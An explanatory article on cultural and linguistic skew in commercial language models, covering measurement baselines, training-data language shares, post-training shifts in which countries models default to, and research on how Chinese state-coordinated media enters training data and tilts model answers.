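# Cultural and linguistic skew in commercial language models from different countries

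## What is cultural and linguistic skew in a language model?

A British user tells an AI assistant their nationality and then asks an everyday question about literature that has no single right answer. The assistant answers Shakespeare when the question is in English and Cervantes when it is in Spanish. Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026) use this example in *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* to illustrate a fault that they then measured in three models.

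Cultural and linguistic skew is a systematic tilt in a model's outputs towards one country's facts, values, firms or language, measured against a stated baseline. Companies in a handful of countries build the commercial assistants that people use nearly everywhere, so a tilt in one product can affect users in many countries.

One odd pair of answers doesn't establish skew, though, because models choose their words partly at random and can give different answers to the same question. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) reports significantly more of this run-to-run variation in languages with little training text. A surprising answer in Persian is therefore weaker evidence of skew than a surprising answer in English, unless someone has asked the question many times.

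### How an answer comes about

A large language model writes by predicting the next token (a word or a meaningful part of one) from patterns in a vast amount of text. This is roughly the definition in *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises the US Congress.

The model learns to do this in pretraining. The developer runs it on a very large collection of documents and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions. These collections contain much more text in some languages than in others. Resck and colleagues report that Spanish made up 4.47% and Persian 0.88% of a 2026 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

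A pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training is everything the developer does next to make it a useful one. The developer first trains the model on example questions and answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning, and then usually trains it in further rounds on ratings of its own replies. During post-training, the developer decides what a good answer looks like and which questions the model should decline.

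The service layer is the software that the provider adds around the finished model. It includes hidden instructions that the provider places before the user's first message, which can set a tone or rule out a subject. It may include filters that delete a reply after the model has written it. It often includes web search, which fetches pages and adds their text to the model's input, so the answer partly depends on what the search engine ranked first.

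The same model can behave in two ways depending on the service layer. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, without the original provider's filters or hidden instructions. A closed model is available only through its developer's app or programming interface. USCC points out that most models called "open" are only open-weight, meaning the developer has released the weights but not the training data. A result for "DeepSeek" needs a label showing whether it came from the app or a downloaded copy, because the app runs under its provider's control and China's content rules, while a downloaded copy reflects only what the model learned in training.

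### Model, language and place

Resck and colleagues write the answer to a question as

y = M(u, x, l)

where M is the model, u is whatever the model receives about the user, x is the content of the question and l is the language of the prompt. The notation is handy because it keeps apart things that tend to move together in ordinary life.

Model origin, the country of the company that trained the model, enters through M. A difference between one American model and one Chinese model may reflect the companies rather than their countries. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) put questions from Swiss popular votes to eight models. In German, GPT-5.4 chose "yes" on 48% of them, Claude on 50%, and the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek on 45% and 54%. The lowest and highest rates both came from American models, Grok at 6% and Llama at 65%. On these questions the company mattered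 much more than the country, and a test with one model from each country would have missed that.

The language of a prompt can change the direction of a model's cultural skew. In *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate*, Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o 100 everyday questions on topics such as food, festivals and manners, first in English and then in Chinese. GPT-4o also graded the answers. It rated 40 of the English answers as leaning Western and none as leaning East Asian, compared with 8 and 38 of the Chinese answers. Switching to Chinese mostly changed which way the answers leaned, since the number with no lean fell only from 60 to 53.

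The user's location can affect the reply through u, if the user or the app supplies it, or through the service layer. A provider can estimate where a connection comes from, localise the search results, apply local law or withdraw the product. Tests of the user's location are easy to confuse with tests of the country under discussion. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, describes an audit by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. The Board asked ten models for criticism of governments in ten countries and compared how often they refused. It varied the country under discussion, which belongs to x, but ran every test from Australia, so its results don't show whether a user in Bangkok would get the same reply as a user in Sydney.

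Language and location are also hard to separate because someone who writes in Korean is probably in Korea, and an answer based on that assumption may help the user. The assumption is unjustified once the user has said that they are British, which is why Resck and colleagues class the Cervantes answer as a failure to follow instructions.

Skew takes several forms. A model may withhold information, by refusing a question or leaving out what a rival model includes. It may have a political slant, favouring one side in answers about a government or a border dispute. Its answers to moral and social questions may be closer to the opinions of one country's people than to another's. It may get one country's school system and holidays right and another's wrong. It may write natural English but stilted Swahili. Its recommendations on what to buy or where to stay may favour one country's firms.

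### Skewed compared with what?

A tilt is always a tilt away from something, and four baselines are in common use.

The simplest standard is that a model should give the same answer in every language, which can be checked with translations alone. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in German, French, Italian and Romansh on 97.9% of the Swiss votes, Claude on 93.8%, DeepSeek on 81.2% and Mistral on 50.0%. However, language had a statistically reliable effect only for Mistral and Llama. DeepSeek changed its answer on almost one vote in five but did not lean reliably in any language, so this evidence shows inconsistency rather than skew. Mistral's "yes" rate ranged from 17% in German to 82% in Romansh. The Romansh figure should be read with caution because it excludes the 42% of questions the model refused, and counting those as "no" would lower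 it to about 48%.

Raw agreement also flatters a model that picks the same option whatever the question. Resck and colleagues therefore use a version of Fleiss's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between raters, with languages in the place of raters:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the share of language pairs that agree, and P_e is the share that would agree by chance, given how often the model picks each option. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. Across eight languages, Google's Gemma 2 (27 billion weights) scored 0.58, Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 billion) 0.41 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (3 billion) 0.31. The Chinese model scored lowest, but it was also much smaller than the other two, so the ranking is weak evidence that a model's country of origin affects its score.

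One weakness of consistency as a standard is that a model that gives the same wrong answer in eight languages scores perfectly. Not everyone wants consistency, either. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) asked professionals whether medical answers should stay the same across languages or adapt, then had 11 open-weight models answer in the role of such professionals. The models overestimated how much medical and language-technology specialists favour consistency.

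A second baseline is the opinions of the local population. Researchers ask a model questions from an international poll such as the World Values Survey and compare its answers with those of people in each country. This method suits questions of value, which have no correct answer to look up. However, it treats each country as its average, which represents minorities and evenly divided countries poorly.

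For recommendations, the natural baseline is the market in the user's country: which products are on sale, at what price, and which firms people there use. An assistant fails by this baseline if it sends a shopper in Lagos to a retailer that doesn't deliver to Nigeria. The last of the four baselines is documented fact, which covers dates, laws, election results and recorded events. It is the most reliable of the four where good records exist, but it is of little use where a state has destroyed its records or never kept any.

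Resck and colleagues mention a case in which the baselines give different results. A user from Mexico gets the answer typical of the United States in every language. Suppose the question was what to have for breakfast and the answer was cold cereal with milk. By the first baseline there is no skew, since the answer never changes. Compared with what most Mexicans would say, the answer may well be skewed. It doesn't conflict with market reality, because Mexican shops sell cereal, and there is no documented fact about what somebody ought to eat. Which baseline a correction should aim for is a separate question.

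Tan and colleagues tried to avoid the choice by counting an answer as unbiased if it favoured no culture, for instance by listing the Jordanian dish mansaf and the East African staple ugali alongside hotpot and roast chicken. But the results depended heavily on which model did the grading. When eight models graded the same 100 English answers from GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B passed 10 of them as neutral, and GLM4, a Chinese model, passed 99.

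### Who builds the models, and who uses them

American companies build ChatGPT (OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic), Gemini (Google), Grok (xAI) and Meta's models. Chinese models include DeepSeek, Qwen (Alibaba), Kimi (Moonshot), GLM (Z.ai) and those of Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun. Munga (2026) observes in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* that the leading American laboratories usually keep their models closed, while the leading Chinese ones more often release open weights.

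There are fewer models elsewhere. France has Mistral and its assistant Le Chat, and Canada has Cohere. Yandex and Sber run Russian assistants. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi makes Falcon, Saudi Arabia has the Arabic model ALLaM, Naver builds HyperCLOVA X in Korea, and Sarvam AI works on Indian languages. Many of these are national models, meaning that they were built with one country's language, market or rules in mind.

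Some models also have more than one country of origin. Sunflower, a multilingual model from Uganda, is a retrained version of Alibaba's Qwen 3, so a Chinese company did the pretraining and a Ugandan developer did the last stage of training. Munga reports that the same developer used Google's open-weight Gemma for newer work, partly because Gemma needs less computing power and can run on phones.

Figures on use count different groups of people, so they can seem to contradict each other. *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, estimates that American models drew about 93% of visits to chatbot websites worldwide in August 2025. ChatGPT alone had 1.2 billion weekly users by November 2026, according to an OpenAI product lead whose interview with Big Technology is summarised in ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026).

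Chinese models have a much larger share of developer usage than of web visits. *LLM Market Share* (Ermut) gives both measures for November 2025, when China had 51% of developer usage and roughly 7% of web visits. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports usage on OpenRouter, a platform through which programmers send requests to about 400 models. In the week of 5 to 11 October 2026, Chinese models processed 86.74 trillion tokens there and American models 18.97 trillion. OpenRouter's figures don't represent the whole market because they exclude everyone who goes directly to a provider. Web visits don't count the use of Chinese models inside other companies' products. Xinhua's *Chinese AI gaining popularity in Kenya for affordability, performance, customization* (2026) describes one such product, JibuDocs,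 a Kenyan document tool whose customers may never learn which country's model processes their files.

Chatbot use also varies by region. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimated DeepSeek's market share at the end of 2025 at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia, with low use in North America and Europe. It estimated that DeepSeek's use in Africa was two to four times as high as in other regions. The estimates come from Microsoft's own device data, adjusted for devices the data doesn't cover. *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ClickOrlando, reported that Belarus and Cuba had few AI users and that DeepSeek often did well where it was the default chatbot on Chinese-made phones. Smaller builders depend heavily on their own region. The World Bank found that Le Chat drew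 69% of its traffic from Europe.

Most audits of skew tested models older than the ones now in use. Resck and colleagues' 2026 study covered three models from 2024. The political studies that Osmonbekov describes include GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, whereas by October 2026 the models in heavy use on OpenRouter included DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5. Some abilities have changed enormously between older and newer models. Microsoft reports that GPT-3.5 scored 16 on Korea's university entrance exam, GPT-4o 75 and GPT-5 100, so an old finding about poor Korean is probably out of date. Political slant and brand preferences may not have shifted at the same pace or in the same direction. Even a recent paper, *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), warns against applying its findings to later versions of Claude. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in six European languages during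 one week of April 2026.

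## How does training make some countries the default?

A language's share of the text on the web often bears little relation to how many people speak it. Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, list the shares of 24 languages in Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot beside rough numbers of speakers. Ten of them show the pattern:

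| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of Common Crawl |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1,528 | 44.8% |
| Russian | 253 | 6.1% |
| German | 134 | 6.0% |
| Japanese | 126 | 5.2% |
| Chinese | 1,184 | 5.2% |
| Spanish | 558 | 4.4% |
| Hindi | 609 | 0.19% |
| Bengali | 284 | 0.11% |
| Swahili | 87 | 0.010% |
| Hausa | 94 | 0.003% |

Japanese has about 27 times as much text as Hindi and about a fifth as many speakers. Galician, with 2.4 million speakers in Spain, has ten times as much text as Hausa. English has a similar lead when websites are counted instead of text. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) puts it at 49.5% in August 2026, followed by Spanish at 6.0%. According to Common Crawl's crawl notes, its crawler requests English content, so a site with several language versions may well return the English one. This may add a little to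 the English share of the archive.

Developers filter the web text they train on, add books and code, and decide how much of each language to keep, but the companies behind the big assistants rarely publish the resulting mix. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) notes that even models' technical reports leave out detailed figures on pretraining data. It instead has each model generate 100,000 passages of 1,000 tokens from an empty prompt and counts the languages that appear. This method assumes that a model's unprompted output resembles its training data, and the main check on that assumption is Llama 2, an old model for which Meta did publish language shares.

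More reliable figures are available for smaller research models. *MrBERT* (2026) describes an encoder, a type of model that classifies and searches text rather than chatting, and lists its training tokens by language. English made up 4.12 trillion of the 6.11 trillion tokens, or 67%. Spanish came second with 8.6%, three times the German share, although Common Crawl holds more German than Spanish. *ModernELECTRA* (2026) describes another encoder, whose training text was 47.5% English at the start and 29.8% by the third stage. Developers can vary the language mix considerably, within the limits of the text available on the web.

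### How developers boost small languages

A common way to use that room is to sample small languages more often than their size would justify. If n_i is the amount of text available in language i, the language's share of training becomes

p_i = n_i^α / Σ_j n_j^α

where the sum runs over all the languages in the mix. With α = 1 every language keeps its natural share, and with α = 0 all languages get equal shares. Developers pick something in between.

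If three languages have 90, 9 and 1 per cent of the text, setting α to 0.5 means taking the square root of each percentage, which gives 9.49, 3 and 1. Dividing each root by their total, 13.49, gives new shares of about 70, 22 and 7 per cent. This reduces the largest language's share from 90 times the smallest's to about nine and a half times.

The boost repeats existing text rather than adding new text. In a training run of a given length, the model trains on each document in the smallest language about seven times as often as it would without the boost, and it learns less from a seventh pass over a document than from a new one.

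Large gaps also remain after taking the square root of each language's share of the text. *ModernELECTRA* used α = 0.5 for its 45 languages other than English, but Russian still made up 4.7% of the first stage and Yiddish 0.05%. A ratio of about 94 to 1 after taking square roots implies a ratio of several thousand to one in the available text. Sampling can also widen the differences. In the training mix of *TokEval* (2026), a set of tests for the software that splits text into tokens, Russian rose from 33% of the multilingual source text to 54%, partly because sampling by document favors languages with long documents. Tamil made up 0.1% of the whole mix.

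A further problem is that the formula balances languages rather than countries. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) labelled the places described in CulturaX, a public collection of web text. Among Spanish passages with cultural content and an identifiable place, 32% were about Spain, 13% about Mexico and 13% about Argentina. Doubling the Spanish share would therefore add more text about Spain than about Mexico, which has well over twice as many people. In Portuguese, 74% of such passages were about Brazil. The formula also doesn't consider who wrote the text, including whether it came from state-controlled media.

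### Less culture in the later stages

Sahu and colleagues at the research arm of the Canadian company Cohere focused mainly on what happens after pretraining. They used Cohere's Command A model to label 5.6 million items from ten public datasets. The labels covered each item's subject, place, language and type of cultural content: knowledge (such as what a festival commemorates), social dynamics (such as how to approach strangers in the United States), preferences, bias, general cultural references or none. They gave the model the full text of web pages but only the user's prompt from post-training data, assuming that a prompt about a culture will get an answer about that culture.

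Sahu and colleagues found cultural content in 65% of their CulturaX sample of pretraining data. The share was 12% in Dolci Instruct SFT, a large collection for supervised fine-tuning, and 18% in UltraFeedback, which developers use to train models on ratings of their replies. It was 0.8% in OpenThoughts, a collection for training step-by-step reasoning. The researchers describe a consistent decline from stage to stage, but the share is higher in UltraFeedback than in Dolci. The clear drops come after pretraining and in the reasoning data.

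Much of the fall comes from a change in subject matter. Mathematics accounts for 42% of the labelled Dolci prompts and 89% of OpenThoughts, and mathematics problems seldom involve a country. But the share also fell within subjects. In the humanities and arts, it fell from 88% of web pages to 49% of Dolci prompts and 36% of UltraFeedback prompts. Post-training data can have a higher share, as in the Aya Dataset (68%), which volunteers from many countries wrote for fine-tuning.

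The size of the drop is less certain than its direction. The web sample could exaggerate the drop, because a whole web page has many more chances to mention a local dish or holiday than a one-line prompt does. The sample was also mostly non-English, unlike most real training mixes, because it took up to 100,000 English documents and 10,000 from each other language. Loose labelling of translation prompts could understate the drop. 95% of them counted as cultural, and one example is a request to put some text about a knight and a "Crescent King" into Brazilian Portuguese. The labels are also unreliable. On Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as Fleiss's kappa, Command A's culture labels scored 0.27 against the majority of human annotators in English, 0.61 in Hindi and 0.11 in traditional Chinese. The annotators agreed with one another about equally poorly. In the reasoning data,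 the cultural share is so close to zero that even a large error would leave it tiny.

### Why Japan?

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues tested which countries models mention when a question doesn't specify one, which counting cultural references in the training data doesn't show. GPT-5.1 drafted 1,320 such questions, 20 on each of 66 topics from festivals to work culture, and the researchers reviewed them. They put the questions in 24 languages to eight models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-Next and DeepSeek V3.2. GPT-4o mini then listed the countries in each answer, and in a hand check of 264 answers it got the country right 98% of the time.

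The language of the prompt had the strongest influence on which country an answer referred to. On average, 66% of answers referred to a country where that language is official. The figure was 83% for Assamese and 31% for English, even though English is official in many countries. Much of this is reasonable, since someone who asks in Assamese about wedding customs probably has India in mind.

Excluding those home references, the models referred to Japan most often across the 24 languages, an average of 577 times per language, out of 10,560 answers. The United States followed with 414, India with 197 and China with 170. Even in English, where the United States counts as a home country, the models referred to Japan 2,893 times and to the United States 2,028 times.

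How often the models refer to Japan varies with the language of the prompt, though the paper's title says that *all* models are obsessed with it. English, Chinese and Russian prompts produced nearly half of the references to Japan. In 11 of the 24 languages, including Hindi, Korean, Swahili and Basque, the models referred to the United States more often than to Japan. If a Swahili speaker asks an open question and doesn't get an East African answer, the answer is more likely to be American than Japanese.

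To find out when the preference arises, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared eight open-weight models before and after post-training, in English only. Four of the eight are enough to show how differently they changed. The numbers are references to each country across the 1,320 questions:

| Model | Japan | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 164 → 407 | 144 → 391 | 85 → 25 |
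| Gemma 2 27B | 100 → 250 | 202 → 285 | 71 → 23 |
| Mistral 7B | 98 → 233 | 146 → 580 | 73 → 34 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 180 → 343 | 606 → 386 | 67 → 192 |

References to Japan rose in all eight models after post-training. The paper also reports a sharp rise for the United States, but references to it rose in only four models and fell in the other four, including all three sizes of Qwen. Post-trained models also answered more often, failing to give a usable country for 13 questions on average, compared with 243 before post-training. On average, the models already defaulted to the United States after pretraining. References to it slipped from 28% to 26% of answered questions with post-training, while references to Japan rose from 14% to 26%.

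Post-training also made the models' references to countries less evenly spread. Normalised entropy, which is 1 when references are spread equally over all the countries mentioned and 0 when they all go to one, fell from 0.73 to 0.65 on average. The models mentioned more countries in total after post-training (149, up from 116), but most of the additional countries came up only rarely.

The Allen Institute for AI publishes a version of its OLMo models from the middle of post-training, straight after supervised fine-tuning, so the effect of that step can be measured separately. OLMo 3 (7 billion weights) referred to Japan 35 times before fine-tuning, 395 times after it and 478 times at the end of post-training. The version before fine-tuning failed to give a country for 608 questions, but even as a share of the questions answered, references to Japan rose from 5% to 32% with fine-tuning. In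 the older OLMo 2 of the same size, fine-tuning increased references to the United States from 97 to 520 and references to Japan from 64 to 130. Fine-tuning therefore favoured different countries in two generations of model from the same developer, which suggests that the particular examples used matter a great deal.

To get answers from models that had only been through pretraining, the researchers gave them a prompt with worked examples. Two of the examples mentioned a country, and the researchers threw out answers that repeated those countries, which makes the exact counts before and after further training hard to compare. The prompt probably doesn't explain the result, though, because Japan and the United States still tended to come out high when the finished OLMo models were given the same prompt.

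In Fernandez de Landa and colleagues' counts, post-training increased references to China in all three sizes of the Chinese model Qwen, nearly tenfold in the smallest, and reduced them in all five American and French models. This doesn't fit well with their conclusion that post-training makes models more alike, whatever country they come from. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, found a similar pattern in politics. They made seven open-weight models choose between countries in paired scenarios, before and after post-training, and six shifted in the direction associated with their developer's country or region. The French model Mistral favoured France only when the prompt was in French, which may be why its references to France fell from 41 to 18 in the English-only culture test. Post-training seems able to push a model towards both its developer's country and a default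 country it shares with other models.

### What the model holds but doesn't say

When a model can't name the Finnish sky god, it may never have learned the name, or it may have learned it but fail to produce it. In *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026) tried to distinguish these two cases in 18 open models from eight families, the largest with 35 billion weights. They took 27 roles from an index of folklore motifs, such as the supreme sky god or the sun god, and identified the figure who fills each one in ten traditions, including Greek, Norse, Finnish, Ukrainian, Egyptian and Chinese, for a total of 270 names.

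The researchers first looked inside the models. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, each producing a long list of numbers that the next layer uses. The researchers entered sentences that gave a figure's name and role but not the culture, and recorded these numbers. They then trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to predict from the numbers which of the ten traditions the figure belonged to. At the best layer, the probe was right 79% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

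Then they asked the models directly for names, such as that of the sun god in Egyptian mythology. The models got 26% right. For all 18 models, the most common outcome was that the probe identified the tradition but the model gave a wrong name. Larger models did better, but the gap didn't close in any model family.

The contrast between 79% and 26% exaggerates how much knowledge goes unused. A classifier given only the spelling of the names scored 60%, so a good part of the probe's success may come from names that look Finnish or Japanese. Recognising that a name is Finnish is also easier than recalling it. A multiple-choice version gives a fairer comparison. The models had to pick the right figure from the ten who fill the same role in different traditions, and they scored 67%, so they could often recognise a name that they failed to produce.

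It is less clear whether models replace the missing names with more famous ones. In the multiple-choice test, 49% of the errors on Roman gods were the Greek counterpart, compared with about 11% if errors were random. But when models wrote freely, their wrong answers varied. When a model failed on all five wordings of a question, its five answers shared a first word only 1.1% of the time. This looks more like unreliable recall than consistent substitution of a more famous name such as Zeus.

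The language of the question changed which names the models gave. Greek figures came up more often in English than in Greek, by 24 percentage points, while Chinese and Finnish figures came up slightly more often in Chinese and Finnish, by 7 and 6 points. Those last two differences are not much larger than the 4-point change in a control that varied only the English wording. Chelombitko and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the language in which scholars have written a mythology down. The modern literature on Greek and Egyptian gods is largely in English.

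An older idea is that multilingual models process text internally in English. The evidence comes from the logit lens, a technique that applies a model's final step to a middle layer to convert its intermediate numbers into words. Wendler and colleagues used it in 2024 to argue that models process text in their dominant language and translate at the last layer. If that is right, a model asked in French for the Chinese word for "flower" would represent the English word before producing the Chinese one. English would then be an intermediate step between all the other languages, and English associations could influence answers in any of them. The logit lens is imprecise, however, because models aren't trained to have their middle layers read this way.

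Chelombitko and colleagues object to a strong version of the idea, in which everything foreign loses its distinctness when the model converts it into English. If that were true, the probe should have failed to tell the traditions apart, but the probe failed and the model also gave a wrong name in only 18% of cases on average. However, a model could easily work in English and still distinguish Zeus from Perun, because English has names for both, and the probe's sentences were in English anyway. The result shows only that distinctions between cultures can survive an English pivot, so it doesn't rule out the milder version of the idea.

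Yu, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Entangled in Representations*, found a less clear-cut result in three smaller models. They took the internal numbers behind an answer about one country, inserted them into a second prompt that asked for a list of cultural items, and counted how many of the items distinctive of one country also turned up for another. The overlaps were uneven, which they interpreted as a sign that cultures blur together inside the model and not just in its output. Little-documented cultures blurred less, probably because the models held little about them. The two studies can both be right, because a probe needs only one reliable difference to tell Ukraine from Greece, and the rest of what the model holds about them may still overlap.

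### Does the skew simply mirror the web?

Models tend to refer to more countries in languages that have more text in Common Crawl. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues counted the different countries that models referred to in each language and compared the count with the language's share of Common Crawl. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.84 (1 would be a perfect match). The models referred to an average of 157 countries in English and 38 in Amharic. Some of the difference between languages arises because the models failed to answer. They gave no usable country for 31% of the Hausa questions, for example, though such failures are also to be expected in a language with so little text.

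The amount of text is much worse at predicting *which* country becomes the default. Russian and German each have more text in Common Crawl than Japanese does, but excluding home references, the models referred to Japan an average of 577 times per language, compared with 92 for Germany and 33 for Russia. Text about Japan in other languages doesn't obviously explain Japan's lead either. In the English part of CulturaX, cultural passages most often described the United States, India, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada.

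The fine-tuning data doesn't settle why a model favours some countries. Sahu and colleagues labelled the prompts in Dolci, the fine-tuning collection the Allen Institute built for OLMo 3, and India came up most often in the cultural ones. Yet after fine-tuning and the later stages, OLMo 3 referred to India 89 times and to Japan 478 times. Sahu and colleagues didn't label the example answers, which are what a model learns to produce in fine-tuning. If those answers refer to Japan whenever a question is open-ended, that would explain the result. Other models wrote some of the examples, so the tendency could even pass from one model to the next. Nobody seems to have counted how often the example answers mention each country.

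Researchers disagree about whether models lack cultural knowledge or fail to express it. Cohere's *The Culture Funnel* (2026), the company's own summary of its study, challenges the common assumption that models already contain the knowledge and only need the right prompt to bring it out. Chelombitko and colleagues argue that the knowledge is mostly there but gets lost when the model produces an answer, so more pretraining on neglected cultures would do little to fix most of the failures they found. The disagreement is partly due to a difference in subject. Gods and their roles are well documented even for small countries, but how people in those countries write a letter of condolence or split a restaurant bill is not, so models may never have had text about it to learn from.

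The two views could also describe one process, in which a model learns a name from web text and is then almost never trained to use it in post-training. The mythology study can't confirm this because it didn't compare the same models before and after post-training. Running its questions on the three published stages of OLMo would be a fairly easy way to find out.

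## How does state-controlled media reach models built in other countries?

American developers aren't subject to Chinese censorship, but much of the Chinese text they train their models on comes from an internet that China's government controls. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature, examines how this affects American models. The decisive experiment would be to train a commercial model with and without state media and compare the results. Nobody outside the companies can do that, so the researchers ran six smaller studies, each covering one step in the path from a government's press office to a chatbot's answer.

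They mainly used what they call state-coordinated media, drawn from two collections. One holds 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had traced to scripts from the central government. Both commercial and party newspapers print these scripts. The other collection holds 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

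### State wording in an open training collection

Commercial training sets are secret, so Waight and colleagues searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, about 189 million web documents. They split each document into overlapping sequences of five words and measured how much it shared with each state article, using cosine similarity. If no sequence occurs twice in the same document, this works out as

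s = k / √(n × m)

where n and m are the numbers of sequences in the two documents and k is the number they share. Two pages with 500 sequences each must share 100 of them to reach 0.2, the cut-off for a match. Two research assistants checked pairs just above the cut-off and judged that 86% and 95% of them involved copying, either from each other or from some third text.

About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese collection. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, between 3% and 24% matched, depending on the keyword, while documents about football or the weather matched at close to the overall rate.

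Most of the 3.1 million matching pages share only some passages with a state article. Only 12% of the matching pages come from a known government or Chinese news site, compared with 8% of all Chinese documents. The ten sites with the most matches include those of a biotechnology company and a machine manufacturer. Waight and colleagues think that official phrases spread mostly by repetition across the Chinese web, and less often by direct copying from newspapers.

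*State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers' own article for general readers in Good Authority, describes state content as 41 times more common in the collection than Chinese Wikipedia. The comparison is uneven because it counts any page that shares wording with state media but, for Wikipedia, only pages at Wikipedia's own web address. When the researchers matched Wikipedia's text in the same way as the state articles, 0.13% of documents matched. By that measure, state media is still about 12 times as common, even though anyone can copy Wikipedia for free.

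State-controlled media reaches models built in other countries partly for commercial reasons. State outlets don't depend on subscriptions and often leave their articles open to everyone, including web crawlers. Many independent newspapers charge readers, and some are suing AI companies to keep their articles out of training. Censorship also removes text critical of the government, so the remaining text can favour the government even if officials wrote none of it.

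### Do commercial models remember it?

A company could have filtered state material out of its training data, so Waight and colleagues tested whether commercial models had memorised any of it. They selected 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguished state-coordinated articles from the rest of the Chinese web, and about as many phrases typical of the rest. In January 2025, they gave five models the first ten words of each phrase and compared the continuation with the real ending. They counted a phrase as memorised if changing fewer than 40% of the characters would turn the model's ending into the real one.

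The models (GPT-3.5 Instruct, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus) completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases. They completed the ordinary phrases at the same rate or lower, even though those included some of the most common text on Chinese web pages, such as the notice that a site doesn't necessarily endorse an article it has reposted.

Official Chinese is full of set phrases, so perhaps anyone who knew the style could finish them. Waight and colleagues tested this by looking up how each ten-word opening continued in 9.5 million web documents and calculating the entropy of the continuations:

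H = −Σ p_i log p_i

Here p_i is the share of cases in which the opening continued in the i-th way. An opening that always continues the same way scores 0. The median score was 0.84 for the state phrases and 0.002 for the ordinary ones, so the state phrases were harder to guess.

In a stricter test, the researchers took 6,499 random three-sentence passages from scripts that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day. The five models produced 50 near copies in total, 26 of them from Claude 3 Opus. Several were messages of condolence from Xi, which are so formulaic that a model might produce a close match without having memorised one. Others reported an interest-rate cut and the dates of a public holiday. This is good evidence that scripted news was in the training data of American models. It isn't evidence of slant, because a model can reproduce such passages without favouring the Chinese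 government in its other answers.

### Adding state news to a model's training

To find out whether such text changes a model's politics, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 (13 billion weights), which had had very little Chinese text in its original training. They made three versions, each with a different kind of Chinese text:

- scripted news
- other articles from newspapers under state control, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
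- general web text from CulturaX, matched by length, without any document that shared much wording with state-coordinated media

Each version received 64,000 training examples of up to 512 tokens, and the researchers saved a copy after every 6,400. They then fine-tuned every copy on the same set of mostly English instructions so that it could answer questions, and asked it 144 questions in Chinese about China. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from a Llama 2 model that had received only the fine-tuning, and picked the one more favourable to China. If the added text had made no difference, GPT-4o would have picked the new version's answer about half the time.

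After 6,400 examples of scripted news, the new version won almost 80% of the comparisons. The two other kinds of text also pushed the win rate above half, though by less. The answers to one question, whether China is an autocracy, give an idea of the differences after the full 64,000 examples:

| Text added | Gist of the answer |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
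| General web text | Yes, with a government led by the Communist Party |
| Other state-controlled news | No, it is a socialist state with a hybrid system |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democratic country |

Training a version only on scripted news would have proved very little without the comparison texts. Any Chinese text might make a model more favourable to China, because people tend to write warmly about their own country, and the general web text controls for this. The other newspaper articles control for the possibility that any news about party congresses and economic plans has the same effect. Scripted news had a larger effect than either comparison text, so something about the scripts themselves must have contributed.

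The Chinese government influenced both comparison texts, however. It controls the newspapers that published the other articles, and it censors the web that supplied the general text. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of scripting and probably understates the effect of press control as a whole. Another version of the model, trained on Taiwanese newspapers converted to simplified characters, would have come closer to showing how Chinese text affects a model without Beijing's influence.

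A single answer can also be misleading. The version trained on general web text answered that local elections in China are fair and added that China has a multi-party system. The version trained on unscripted state-controlled news responded to the same question by noting that candidates need government approval.

It is hard to say how much of this effect would carry over to a commercial model. Models are more strongly affected by what they train on last, which in this experiment was the state news. A company would mix such text with trillions of other tokens. Llama 2 had also trained on hardly any other Chinese text that could dilute the state news. The effect shrank when the researchers translated the fine-tuning instructions into Chinese, which suggests that ordinary post-training in Chinese could offset some of it. However, the main result held for a newer model, Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights),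 and it also held when GPT-4o rated each answer on its own instead of against another.

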